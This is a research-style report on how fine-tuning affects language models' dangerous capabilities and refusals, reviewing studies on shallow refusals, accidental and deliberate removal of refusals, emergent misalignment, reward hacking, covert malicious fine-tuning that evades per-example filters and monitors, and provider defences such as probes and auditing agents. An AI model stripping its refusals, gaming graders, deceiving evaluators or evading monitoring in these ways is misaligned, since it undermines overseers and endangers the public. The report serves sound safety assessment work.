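SFT adjusts the weights to increase the sum of log p(y | x) over the customer's examples, where p(y | x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x. Since the customer supplies y, the model can learn an answer it would never have produced otherwise. Customers use this to teach a format, such as the code patches that Genie writes, or a procedure, such as finding the relevant code first, as Genie does. They can also teach a judgement that depends on local rules, such as which messages a clinic treats as urgent.

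RFT starts from what the model already does. In a common version, the model makes several attempts at each prompt, and training weights each attempt by its score minus the average score for that prompt. If four attempts score 0, 0, 1 and 0, the average is 0.25, so training pushes the model towards the successful attempt with a weight of 0.75 and away from each failure with a weight of 0.25. If all four score 0, every weight is 0 and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

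OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, a guide for developers, warns that a model with a 0% success rate cannot improve through RFT. But an assessor can't conclude from a score of zero on a test that RFT won't help someone who wants the skill, because the model's true success rate may be above zero. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts will score zero on a 200-question test about 82% of the time (0.999²⁰⁰). An RFT job with 1,000 prompts and eight attempts at each would still produce about eight successes in every pass, and the model can learn from those.

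*Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) reports that two open models that handle images scored 0 on jigsaw puzzles before reinforcement training, and 66 and 75 after 27,360 steps of it. Customers can also help a model that starts at zero. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning use cases* recommends graders that give partial credit, which lets training reward wrong answers that are closer to correct, and a customer can use SFT to produce the first successes before starting RFT.

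RFT is also limited by its grader, because a model may learn to earn points without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. One sign of this is that scores rise while the visible quality of the output falls (Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft recommends RFT for choosing and calling software tools, applying business rules and extracting data, and advises against it for style. For hazardous skills, this probably means RFT is more useful where a computer can check the result, such as whether code runs. A program can't test whether a laboratory procedure works, so a customer would have to grade the model's output there against known answers.

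The choice of grader can change the gain considerably, even with everything else fixed. *Scaling Agentic Capabilities, Not Context* (2026) trained small open models to use tools while holding the agent software constant, a control that Genie lacked. It reports that one model's score rose from 2.73 to 3.25 with a general-purpose AI judge as the grader, and to 3.87 with a detailed scoring guide. More than half of the larger gain depended on the better grader.

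RFT adds less when the SFT data is already large and varied. *AgentCPM-GUI* (2025), on a model that operates phone apps, found clear gains from RFT on some tests but little or none on two for which the SFT data was like this. Preference tuning, a third method, can also add to SFT. In *Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine*, SFT raised an open Llama model's accuracy in clinical reasoning from 7% to 28%, and preference tuning raised it further to 36%. Reports of a gain should therefore state which methods were used and in what order.

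### Facts, retrieval and prompting

It is harder to teach a model a fact it lacks with RFT than with SFT. *Prior Prompt Engineering for Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that training on mathematics alone often improved answers in science and programming as well. The paper suggests that RFT works more by finding useful ways of answering than by adding knowledge. This should somewhat reassure an assessor who worries about missing facts, but it also means that training data from one field can raise scores in another.

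The medical coding results are good evidence that SFT can teach a model many facts. A diagnosis code is an arbitrary label, so a model that has never learned it can't work it out by reasoning. Training raised the score of a Llama model with only 1 billion parameters from 0% to 98.04% on descriptions with several conditions. The training examples probably covered the codes in the test, in which case the model mainly had to remember them and recognise the illness in different wordings. It scored 69.20% on full clinical notes from real patients, so it couldn't apply some of what it had learned to messier text.

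Training a model on more chemistry data, unlike training it on a code list, does not reliably make it better at the subject. *MolecularIQ* (2026) tested ten open models specialised for chemistry on questions about the structure of molecules. Eight scored below the general models they came from. One fell from 4.7% to 1.9%, while the most successful rose from 6.5% to 8.6%. The models had been trained for other chemistry tasks, and that training didn't carry over to this one.

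By contrast, *ChemOrch* (2025) reports that 500 training examples raised an open Llama model's score on chemistry reasoning from 13.9% to 28.99%. The researchers generated those examples using questions from the test's own benchmark as a starting point, so the training data resembled the test unusually closely. The result therefore overstates the gain in general chemistry skill, though a customer who wants one particular skill will also choose training data that resembles it.

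Fine-tuning a model on a narrow domain can make it worse at other tasks. In *RAFT* (2026), SFT raised the accuracy of Phi-4-mini, a small open model, from 10.3% to 16.2% in one domain, but its score on a general test fell from 52.5 to 17.0. This loss hinders misuse only if the task requires the lost abilities. Someone planning a long project would need them, but someone who wants a narrow answer might not, and could use the untuned model for everything else.

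Customers who need facts can use retrieval instead of training. Software looks up relevant documents and places them in the prompt, which changes e′ without changing the model. *Benchmarking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Chemistry* (2025) compared models with and without retrieval. On one chemistry task, retrieval raised all six of GPT-4o's scores, one of them from 47.33 to 60.84. But it lowered the score of an open Llama model with 8 billion parameters from 88 to 70 at describing molecules.

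Customers who can only write prompts can still use retrieval, so an estimate of a model's capabilities before fine-tuning is sold should include what retrieval achieves. If a skill depends mainly on published facts, retrieval may already provide much of the apparent gain from training. Better prompts are another alternative to training. On questions about biomedical papers, *Fine-tuning and structured prompting strategies for question answering* found that GPT-4o beat an open Llama model with 70 billion parameters when both were fine-tuned. When both had prompts written for each question, the Llama model was ahead by 3 to 5%. An assessor who tested with only one of these methods could rank the two models incorrectly.

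### Compute-equivalent gain

Ten points on a database benchmark and ten points on a chemistry exam are hard to compare. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit. They ask how much more computing power, or compute, a developer would have had to spend on the original training to get the same improvement. If a model trained with compute C improves from p to p* after fine-tuning, and an untuned model would need compute C′ to reach p*, then:

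compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C.

Their example is Minerva, which Google made by fine-tuning its PaLM models on 118 gigabytes of scientific and mathematical text. The version with 8 billion parameters beat the untuned PaLM with 540 billion on MATH, a test of hard mathematics problems. All the PaLM models had trained on the same amount of text, so their compute was proportional to their size:

C′ / C > 540 / 8 ≈ 67.

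Fine-tuning was therefore worth more than a 67-fold increase in training compute on this test. It used about a tenth as much compute as pre-training, which is unusually high. Davidson and colleagues estimate that an enhancement typically uses less than 1%. On easier mathematics and general science questions, the same fine-tuning was worth only about a 5-fold increase in training compute.

Often no untuned model matches the tuned model's score, so the compute ratio has to be interpolated. If multiplying compute by r adds D points, and the score rises in proportion to the logarithm of compute, then a gain of Δ points is equivalent to multiplying compute by r^(Δ/D). In another of the paper's cases, a 200-fold increase in compute added 20 points and a new training method added 8, so the method was equivalent to multiplying compute by 200^(8/20), or about 8.

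The measure breaks down when bigger models do no better on a test, because even a tiny improvement from fine-tuning then looks enormous. It can also mislead in less extreme cases, such as comparisons with the large PaLM, which was trained on too little text for its size and so was easier to beat than a well-trained model would have been. The researchers fitted a curve to the MATH results and got a gain of 1,700, which they call implausible. They also relied on published results, and people publishing a method tend to choose tests that make it look good. Their cases date from 2023 or earlier, and developers have since put far more specialised training into their general models, so a customer's fine-tuning may now add less.

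### Whether newer models overtake tuned older ones

The models open to fine-tuning trail the best ones, but tuning them can sometimes give customers more capability than prompting the newest model. A provider that tests only its best model could therefore miss these gains.

Some evidence supports this view. In *A Large Language Model for Chemistry and Retrosynthesis Predictions* (2025), fine-tuning raised an open Qwen model's score on university-level chemistry from 79.17 to 83.33, but the untuned DeepSeek-R1 scored higher. Results on gene identification are harder to compare. The tuned o1-mini of 2024 ranked the right gene first in only 31% of cases. In a 2026 study with Boston Children's Hospital, a workflow built on an OpenAI model found the correct gene and variant in 48 of 51 solved cases, TechInformed reported. But the workflow drew on genome analysis, while o1-mini was given only symptoms,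 so the two results can't show that a general model has overtaken a tuned one.

Other comparisons contradict the argument. The tuned o1-mini outscored o1 a day after o1's release, though with only 200 cases that lead is uncertain. In software engineering, *Training Data for Coding Assistants* reports that a tuned open model with 32 billion parameters and an untuned one with 235 billion each solved 34.4% of SWE-bench Verified in the same agent software. Customers make similar claims about closed models. *Fine-tuning at Ignite 2025*, a Microsoft blog post (AliciaFrame, 2025), quotes the customer-service company Decagon as saying that its small tuned models outperformed larger state-of-the-art ones, but gives no scores.

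Compute-equivalent gain helps to explain why the results differ. Leaving aside other differences between the models, a tuned model beats the best untuned one on a task if:

compute-equivalent gain > C_best / C_tunable.

Suppose the best model used ten times as much compute as the one that customers can tune. Fine-tuning equivalent to a fivefold increase in compute, like Minerva's on the easier tests, would leave the tuned model behind, while the equivalent of a 67-fold increase would put it ahead by a factor of 6.7. If the compute behind the best model then grew fourfold each year, it would catch up in log 6.7 / log 4 years, or about 16 months. These growth figures are only illustrative, but they show that the best model could eventually overtake the tuned one and still do so too late to matter for a model on sale now. It may never overtake tuned models if the provider keeps opening newer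 ones to tuning, as Google has done with its Flash models.

Customers can also use newer models to improve older ones. Davidson and colleagues describe Orca, a small model trained on detailed answers written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and estimate its gain at about a factor of 10. A customer without specialists to write examples might generate them with a stronger model, if that model doesn't refuse and the provider's terms allow it.

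The overtaking argument is therefore most convincing for broad skills such as general reasoning, which every new generation improves. General training may never supply private data, unusual procedures or a good grader, so the argument is least convincing for skills that depend on them. A provider who wants to rely on the argument can check it by giving the tuned older model and the best untuned model the same test with the same tools. Until someone has done that for the hazardous skill in question, it is safer to assume that the tuned older model could outperform the newer one.

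## How fine-tuning weakens refusals, and what that does to an estimate

A tuned model's skill at a hazardous task matters only if the model will use it when asked. Fine-tuning often weakens refusals, even when the data is harmless and the customer has an ordinary purpose, such as improving billing codes. If an estimate made before tuning counted refusals as failures, it can be far too low for the tuned model.

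### Why refusals are shallow

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that refusal training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer. Given 330 harmful requests, Meta's open model Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

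The opening words of a model's answer largely determine the rest. The researchers took the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Google's Gemma-7B, which had not had refusal training, and made every answer start with "I apologize, but I cannot". The share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. In ordinary writing, compliance rarely follows such an apology, and models learn this pattern during pre-training. Refusal training can therefore succeed by making the apology likely while changing little else in the model.

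To see whether this had happened, the researchers compared each refusal-trained model with its base version, token by token. If p and q are the probabilities the two versions give to each possible next token, their Kullback–Leibler divergence is:

D = Σ p log(p / q).

D is zero when the two versions make the same prediction and grows as their predictions move further apart. Suppose refusal training raises the probability that an answer opens with an apology from 10% to 96%. If every other opening is counted as a single alternative, D is 0.96 ln(0.96/0.10) + 0.04 ln(0.04/0.90), or about 2.05. If the two versions give some word much later in a harmful answer probabilities of 50% and 55%, D is only about 0.005. These figures are invented, but in the real models D was also much higher in the first few tokens than later.

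Qi and colleagues blame the way developers train refusals. People who write example refusals don't begin with half a harmful answer and then refuse. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers, and once nearly all of these open with an apology, it has little chance to correct what the model would say after a different opening.

Later fine-tuning can quickly undo a model's training to refuse. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) gives the model a penalty of −log p for each token of the example answer, where p is the probability the model assigned to that token. A helpful opening with a probability of 0.01 adds a penalty of 4.6, while a later word with a probability of 0.6 adds 0.5, so the opening gets the largest correction. When researchers trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmful answers, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9% after six updates to its weights. Six updates can hardly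 have taught the model the content of so many different answers, so most of that content must already have been in the model.

Other research suggests that fine-tuning can remove the refusal while the model still detects the harm. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that internal signals of harmfulness become clearer as a harmful answer gets longer, even though refusals normally come at the start. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning audio models on harmless data suppressed refusals but preserved the detection of harm. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) argues that such fine-tuning disrupts a mechanism on the model's output side that routes harmful requests to a refusal. This would also explain why lost refusals are easy to restore.

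Developers can make refusals deeper. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) changed the order of safety training for three models, which made them suppress unsafe text across a whole answer about three times as strongly as standard preference tuning did. This made it harder to bypass a refusal by supplying the answer's opening words, though refusals that resist this won't necessarily survive fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues tested a more direct remedy, a training objective that penalises large changes to the first tokens, and it reduced the damage from fine-tuning attacks. Providers of fine-tuning APIs run the training themselves and could use such an objective, so an assessor should ask whether they do.

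### Refusals lost by accident

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, measured how fine-tuning on ordinary data affects refusals. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's commercial service and Llama-2-7b-Chat on their own machines. Two of their datasets, Alpaca and Dolly, are public collections of everyday instructions and answers, and a third, LLaVA-Instruct, is about images. The test had 30 harmful requests for each of 11 uses that Meta's or OpenAI's policies prohibit. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of every answer from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share of answers that got a 5.

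| Model | Harmless training data | Harmfulness rate before | After one pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

After one pass of fine-tuning on Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave a maximally harmful answer to about 105 of the 330 requests, compared with 18 before. Refusals about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning consistently weakened more than others, so an assessor should measure refusals on the skill being assessed rather than rely on an average.

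Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally weakened refusals further. Extra passes over the data did not always do so, perhaps because overfitting also lowered the quality of the harmful answers. A test at a provider's default settings may therefore not show how much fine-tuning can weaken refusals.

GPT-3.5 Turbo is an old model, so an assessor shouldn't apply its rates to current models. But newer open models have the same weakness. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that training small adapters on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, substantially weakened the safety of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, though less than harmful data did. Data screening offers little protection here, because mathematics problems contain nothing for a filter to reject.

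Providers can mix examples of refusals into the customer's data. In the 2023 experiments, adding 250 such examples to the Alpaca dataset lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate after fine-tuning from 31.8% to 21.8%. The rate was 19.7% with 500 examples and 22.1% with 1,000, which is still four times the rate before fine-tuning. Researchers have also deliberately removed refusals through commercial fine-tuning services.

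Accidental loss of refusals also gives more people access to weakened versions. If the hospital puts its tuned model into an app for patients, anyone who uses the app can reach a version with weaker refusals, even without a fine-tuning account or training data.

### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can also change how it behaves on unrelated subjects. Betley, Warncke and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. They first reported it in February 2025, and their January 2026 *Nature* paper, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, adds further experiments.

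Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which the example answers contained security flaws and no explanation. As expected, the tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on similar tasks. It also gave harmful answers to harmless questions unrelated to code. For example, it said that AI should enslave humans, and it suggested hiring a hitman to a user who was tired of her husband. Another model scored the answers for harm, and the researchers excluded incoherent ones.

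The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions, while the original never did. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports a rate of 6% on a broader set of 48 questions chosen before the experiment. The 6% rate is a better guide to how often an ordinary user would notice misaligned answers. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

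The effect did not appear after training on secure code, or after training on the same insecure code when the user in the examples had asked for it, for instance to teach a class. Betley and colleagues therefore suspected that the intention implied by the examples matters as well as their content.

Emergent misalignment differs from the loss of refusals. Models trained on insecure code usually still refused openly harmful requests, and models trained to comply with such requests did not become broadly misaligned. A developer who checks only refusals after fine-tuning could therefore miss emergent misalignment. Asking for answers as Python code raised the rate of misaligned answers in every model trained on insecure code, including some that had seemed unaffected.

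Other researchers have reproduced the effect with different data and models. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) found misalignment in a model that handles images, and further training on harmless data only partly reversed it.

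There are two main explanations for why such a narrow lesson spreads. One is that the model infers from the bad examples what kind of author would write them, and then writes like that author everywhere. The other is that some of the internal features that help with the narrow task also affect unrelated behaviour, so training on the task changes that behaviour too.

The persona study tested these explanations on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba. It found a pattern of internal activity that existed before fine-tuning. Removing this pattern from the model's activity throughout fine-tuning cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0%, and adding it to the untuned model produced rates of up to 45.4%. Removing it only from the weight updates left the rate at 26.6%, which is hard to reconcile with the by-product explanation. These results are good evidence for the first explanation,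 but they come from one model.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found signs that the effect depends on what the model was like before fine-tuning. Internal activity in the untuned model helped predict which questions would draw misaligned answers afterward. Refusal training is probably not the sole cause, since Betley and colleagues found the effect in a base model too. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) still treats the cause as an open question. It also cites evidence that the measured rate of misalignment shifts substantially when the same answers are scored with a different judge or threshold, and that the rate can reflect a general loss of ability rather than misalignment.

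Emergent misalignment is a smaller problem for a capability estimate than lost refusals are, because it doesn't by itself make the model answer the harmful requests it used to refuse. But it can still distort a test of a tuned model. Betley and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code were more willing to deceive, so an evaluator can't assume that a poor answer from such a model is its best attempt.

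### Measuring refusals and ability separately

Multiplying two rates gives a rough picture of what a user can get from a model. If c is the share of harmful requests it complies with and a is its accuracy when it does answer, then:

S = c × a.

When c is zero, S is zero whatever the value of a, so a low score caused by refusals provides no information about ability. An evaluator has to measure ability in a way that refusals can't affect.

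*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) does this with separate sets of questions. It measures accuracy with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on knowledge related to dangerous work in biology, chemistry and computer security. The questions are mostly harmless, so models rarely refuse them. The toolkit also picks the answer by taking whichever of the letters A, B, C and D the model gives the highest probability, which yields an answer even from a model that would have refused to write one.

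To measure compliance, the toolkit sends the model 1,111 harmful requests on the same three subjects, and an automated grader decides whether the model complied. A third test uses 100 trivia questions to check whether the model still writes good answers.

The researchers ran these tests on open models before and after fine-tuning. One of their harmless training sets contained 1,000 safe answers, many of them refusals of harmful requests. The results for biology in Meta's Llama 3 family, with c × a worked out from the published rates, were:

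| Model size (parameters) | Accuracy before → after | Compliance before → after | c × a before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 57% → 57% | 2% → 26% | 0.01 → 0.15 |
| 3 billion | 66% → 67% | 3% → 66% | 0.02 → 0.44 |
| 8 billion | 73% → 73% | 0% → 86% | 0.00 → 0.63 |
| 70 billion (Llama 3.3) | 82% → 81% | 18% → 66% | 0.15 → 0.53 |
| 405 billion | 85% → 85% | 3% → 77% | 0.03 → 0.65 |

Before fine-tuning, the 405-billion-parameter model looked about as safe as the 3-billion-parameter one, because its refusals hid its greater knowledge. After the researchers deliberately removed refusals through fine-tuning, c × a rose steadily with model size, from 0.33 for the smallest to 0.68 for the largest. A developer who tests only the refusing version will therefore underestimate its largest models the most.

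Surprisingly, training on refusals can weaken them. The toolkit searches for training settings automatically, so refusals might weaken less for a customer using a provider's defaults. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models generally refused less initially, but the larger ones showed the same change. After the same harmless training, the 72-billion-parameter version's compliance on biology rose from 21% to 94%.

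The same rates separate released ability from added ability. If fine-tuning changes c to c′ and a to a′, then:

c′a′ − ca = (c′ − c)a + c′(a′ − a).

The released part is (c′ − c)a and the added part is c′(a′ − a). For the 405-billion-parameter Llama, the released part is (0.77 − 0.03) × 0.85, or about 0.63, and the added part is zero. Fine-tuning on domain data could also raise a.

The product is an approximation, and Dombrowski and colleagues point out that it will overstate the danger if models answer harmful requests less accurately than harmless questions on the same subject. An evaluator with a helpful-only model can test the hazardous task directly instead of multiplying.

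Hossain and colleagues separate the two measurements differently. Their main safety score, from 0 to 1, reflects whether an answer complies and how specific and convincing it is. For each model and type of modification, they tried 40 combinations of training settings and kept the most harmful result that stayed within their limit on lost general ability. All 21 models scored above 0.74 under at least one type of modification.

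Larger models, tested in a smaller set of trials, were no more resistant. After deliberate fine-tuning of an adapter, Qwen3-32B scored 0.86, compared with 0.81 for the 8-billion-parameter version, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93, compared with 0.83 for its 8-billion-parameter version. Harmless fine-tuning weakened refusals less. Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.35 across the harmless methods and 0.85 across the deliberate ones.

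Both studies used open models as stand-ins for closed ones. Fine-tuning through a closed service may weaken refusals less, since the provider controls the training. The provider can also filter requests and answers outside the model, and a customer's fine-tuning doesn't alter those filters. The compliance rates in these studies are therefore a poor predictor of the rate for any particular closed service. The overall pattern, in which compliance rises sharply while accuracy barely moves, is more likely to carry over because it fits what Qi and colleagues found about where refusals sit.

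### Whether losing refusals costs ability

The knowledge tests show little sign that removing refusals damages a model in ways that would offset some of the danger. Accuracy on biology changed by no more than a point in any of the five Llama models above, and it was just as stable in the deliberately modified versions. Losses were somewhat larger elsewhere. Accuracy on computer security fell from 63% to 54% in the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model after the harmless training.

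Multiple-choice tests can miss the damage that fine-tuning does to a model's writing. Fine-tuning the 1-billion-parameter Llama to remove refusals lowered the quality of its answers to the trivia questions from 80% to 58%. The 405-billion-parameter version fell only from 97% to 92%, and closed commercial models are probably closer to that size.

The loss seems to come from the training rather than from the missing refusals. Dombrowski and colleagues also used refusal ablation, which involves no training and instead edits the weights to remove an internal direction associated with refusing. The edited 8-billion-parameter Llama complied with 98% of the harmful biology requests, and its answer quality was 92%, compared with 93% for the original. Customers of a fine-tuning API can't do this because it requires access to the weights, but the result shows that a model can lose nearly all its refusals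 and keep its ability.

Careless training can severely reduce a model's ability. When Hossain and colleagues looked for the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B without limiting the loss of ability, its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, fell from 59% to 18%. Their main results, which did limit that loss, show that other settings avoid such a collapse. TAR, a defence meant to make refusals harder to remove, reduced ability more than removing refusals did in the main results. A version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with TAR scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro before anyone tampered with it, compared with about 45% for the ordinary version, and the defence lowered the worst harmfulness score by only 0.12.

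Older evidence from a commercial service is consistent with this. In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that their fine-tuned models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, still performed well on harmless tasks, and that models without refusals did slightly better on some of these tasks.

None of these tests covers a long hazardous project, in which small losses of quality could add up over many steps. A developer who believes such losses would protect it can measure them by giving the fine-tuned model the whole project. Without that measurement, an assessor should assume a model that has lost its refusals can still do everything it could before fine-tuning.

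## What screening of training data can and cannot guarantee

To guard against misuse of fine-tuning, a provider can approve customers before they train anything, screen their training data, test the finished model, monitor how people use it, and withdraw access from those who misuse it. Most of these checks are designed to detect harmful content or behaviour. They can keep some dangerous versions of a model out of R, but a model can pass all of them and still be much more capable than the one the developer tested.

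### What each provider documents

In 2023, OpenAI said it passed customers' training data through its moderation tool and a system based on GPT-4 to find examples that conflicted with its safety standards. By August 2024, it was also running automated safety tests on fine-tuned models and monitoring their use. OpenAI's developer guide *Supervised fine-tuning* describes testing each finished model in 13 categories, including hate, self-harm and advice on committing illicit acts. If too many answers in a category fail, OpenAI blocks the model from deployment and tells the customer which category failed.

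OpenAI added more monitoring with GPT-5. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the company classifies requests by risk and warns any organisation that repeatedly sends high-risk ones. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, OpenAI ends the organisation's access to GPT-5. It can also block a single user of a customer's app if the customer sends an identifier for each user, which OpenAI recommends but doesn't require. OpenAI describes this process for GPT-5 and later models, but the models its remaining customers can fine-tune are older, so an assessor shouldn't assume they get the same monitoring.

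Microsoft checks both the training data and the tuned model for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm, according to its *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*. Microsoft stops the training job if the data contains harmful content above a set severity. After training, it simulates conversations with the tuned model and refuses to deploy it if the answers are harmful too often. Customers can't change these thresholds. The document mentions only GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4, so an assessor has to ask which checks apply to GPT-5, which only approved customers can fine-tune. Once a model is in use, Microsoft applies filters, which customers can configure, to prompts and answers. It also runs models that detect abuse.

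Google and Amazon leave more of the work to customers. Google Cloud's *Safety best practices* describes built-in content filters and safety scores, for which customers can choose the thresholds. Google Cloud's *Responsible AI* recommends that customers test their applications for safety and monitor them, and explains how to report abuse. AWS's *Providing secure access, usage, and implementation for generative AI model customization* recommends alerts for training files that contain sensitive information or jailbreak prompts, which are meant to make a model ignore its safeguards. An assessor should ask both companies whether they screen tuning data themselves.

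| Check | OpenAI | Microsoft | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer approval | For less restricted access in the life sciences | For RFT of GPT-5 | Not needed for SFT | For Nova Forge and for looser moderation |
| Data screening | Automated | Automated, four kinds of harm | Ask the provider | Advises alerts; ask the provider |
| Test of the tuned model | 13 categories | Four kinds of harm | Advises customers to test | Ask the provider |
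| Monitoring in use | Automated tests, usage monitoring | Filters, abuse detection | Filters; advises customers to monitor | Moderation, partly adjustable |
| Withdrawal | Blocks users or organisations | Ask the provider | Takes abuse reports; ask the provider | Ask the provider |

Approved customers can also get weaker safeguards. AWS's *Amazon Nova now supports the customization of content moderation settings* (2025) announced that approved businesses could adjust Nova's moderation in four areas, including security, which AWS describes as covering malware. Controls that protect children and privacy stay fixed. OpenAI's programme for the life sciences likewise gives approved organisations a less restricted version of its services. Such programmes limit access to fewer people but give them a model that refuses less, so an assessor has to include the less restricted versions in R.

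Reinforcement fine-tuning leaves a provider less to screen, because the model writes the answers itself during training. A provider can read a grader written as code, but Google and Amazon also let customers run the grader on their own systems. The provider can then see which attempts earned high scores but not the scoring rule, so it would have to infer from those attempts what the customer is teaching the model.

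### Why checking each example is not enough

*Covert Malicious Finetuning* (Halawi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) showed on GPT-4 that fine-tuning on a dataset whose items each look harmless can produce a model that complies with harmful requests.

Better filters can't fully solve this problem. Suppose a filter judges each example separately and accepts a dataset if every example passes. If it accepts datasets D₁ and D₂, it must also accept any dataset a customer assembles from their examples, in any selection, order or number of copies. The filter can therefore guarantee a property of the trained model only if all of those datasets would produce a model with that property.

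Expense rules can fail in the same way. If a company requires approval only for purchases over $500, an employee can make 100 purchases of $400 and spend $40,000 without approval. To limit the total, the company has to add up the purchases.

The same thing happens in fine-tuning without any bad intent, as when thousands of harmless mathematics problems together weaken a model's refusals.

Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limitations in Pointwise Defences of LLM Finetuning APIs*, extend the argument to monitoring a model in use. They argue that looking for individual harmful samples is a fundamentally limited defence, both in training data and in later conversations. In a test on OpenAI's service, they got a tuned model to answer harmful multiple-choice questions. Their attack also evaded a stronger monitoring system they had built, which caught other fine-tuning attacks.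 A multiple-choice answer contains far less information than a set of instructions, so their result doesn't show that an attacker could get long, detailed help in the same way.

### Defences in training and in use

Providers can examine a model's internal activity as well as its text. Youstra and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks*, trained a linear probe to recognise harmful requests from this activity. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activity by a learned weight and adds up the results, and a high total means the request is probably harmful. The idea is that a tuned model has to represent a harmful request internally in order to answer it, even if the text looks innocent.

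The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model, for both harmless and harmful purposes. They trained one probe on the combined activity of several of these versions, then tested it on attacks, including kinds not in its training data. The probe was at least 96.8% accurate on every attack. OpenAI's text-only moderation tool detected almost none of them. A second AI model that classified the text did well on most attacks but was only 46% accurate on one.

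A probe takes little compute to run, and providers have the access it needs to a model's internal activity. But Youstra and colleagues had not tested theirs against attackers who know about it and try to avoid it, or on the kind of attack that Davies and colleagues used. Its accuracy is therefore an estimate for familiar attacks, and future ones may be harder to catch.

Other researchers try to preserve a model's refusals through fine-tuning. *Antibody* (2026) aims to reduce the influence of harmful examples during fine-tuning. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) combines two ways of hardening a model before any customer trains it. This approach needs no access to customers' data and adds no computation when people use the model, so a provider could adopt it without changing its service. Anthropic made a related claim about a commercial product when it opened Claude 3 Haiku to fine-tuning,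 stating that its technique preserved the model's low risk of harmful answers.

These defences may not last. *Safety Anchor* (2026), which proposes a defence of its own, reports that existing ones collapse under persistent fine-tuning. This matters for services such as Google's, which let customers train a tuned model again. An assessor should therefore ask whether a provider tested its defence on one fine-tuning job or a long series. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey of the field, still describes open fine-tuning interfaces as an inherent security risk.

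### Auditing the whole job

A provider can also examine a fine-tuning job as a whole by comparing the training data with the model it produced. OpenAI and Microsoft do part of this when they put questions to the finished model in their safety tests. But a fixed list of questions can miss harmful behaviour that appears only in situations resembling the training data.

Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, therefore had an AI model investigate each job. Their auditor was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, with access to the training data, the original model and the tuned one. It could use these tools in any order:

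- read single examples from the dataset, or get a summary of the whole dataset so that it wouldn't overlook a few bad examples among many good ones
- put the same question to both models and compare the answers
- run a test of 330 harmful requests, if necessary adapted to what it had found in the data
- write and run short programs

The auditor might notice an odd pattern in the data, guess what it was meant to teach, and question the tuned model to test that guess. If the tuned model complied with a harmful request that the original model refused, that was evidence that training had caused the change. The auditor then assigned a risk score from 0 to 10, and the provider would choose the score at which to block a job.

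The researchers tested the auditor on eight malicious fine-tuning jobs and five harmless ones. They had trained all 13 models through OpenAI's fine-tuning API, and the malicious ones had got past the existing defences. For each set of tools, they audited each model 20 times, for a total of 160 audits of malicious models and 100 of harmless ones. The detection rate is the share of malicious-model audits in which the auditor flagged the model, and the false-alarm rate is the same share for harmless models.

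| What the auditor could use | Detection with no false alarms | Detection with 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 0% | 1.4% |
| Standard test of harmful requests | 0.6% | 19.4% |
| Training data | 18.1% | 23.1% |
| Training data and questions | 5.6% | 20.3% |
| Training data, questions and adapted test | 45.3% | 47.7% |
| All tools | 6.2% | 56.2% |
| Ten audits and a lead auditor, with training data and questions | 49.4% | 50.7% |

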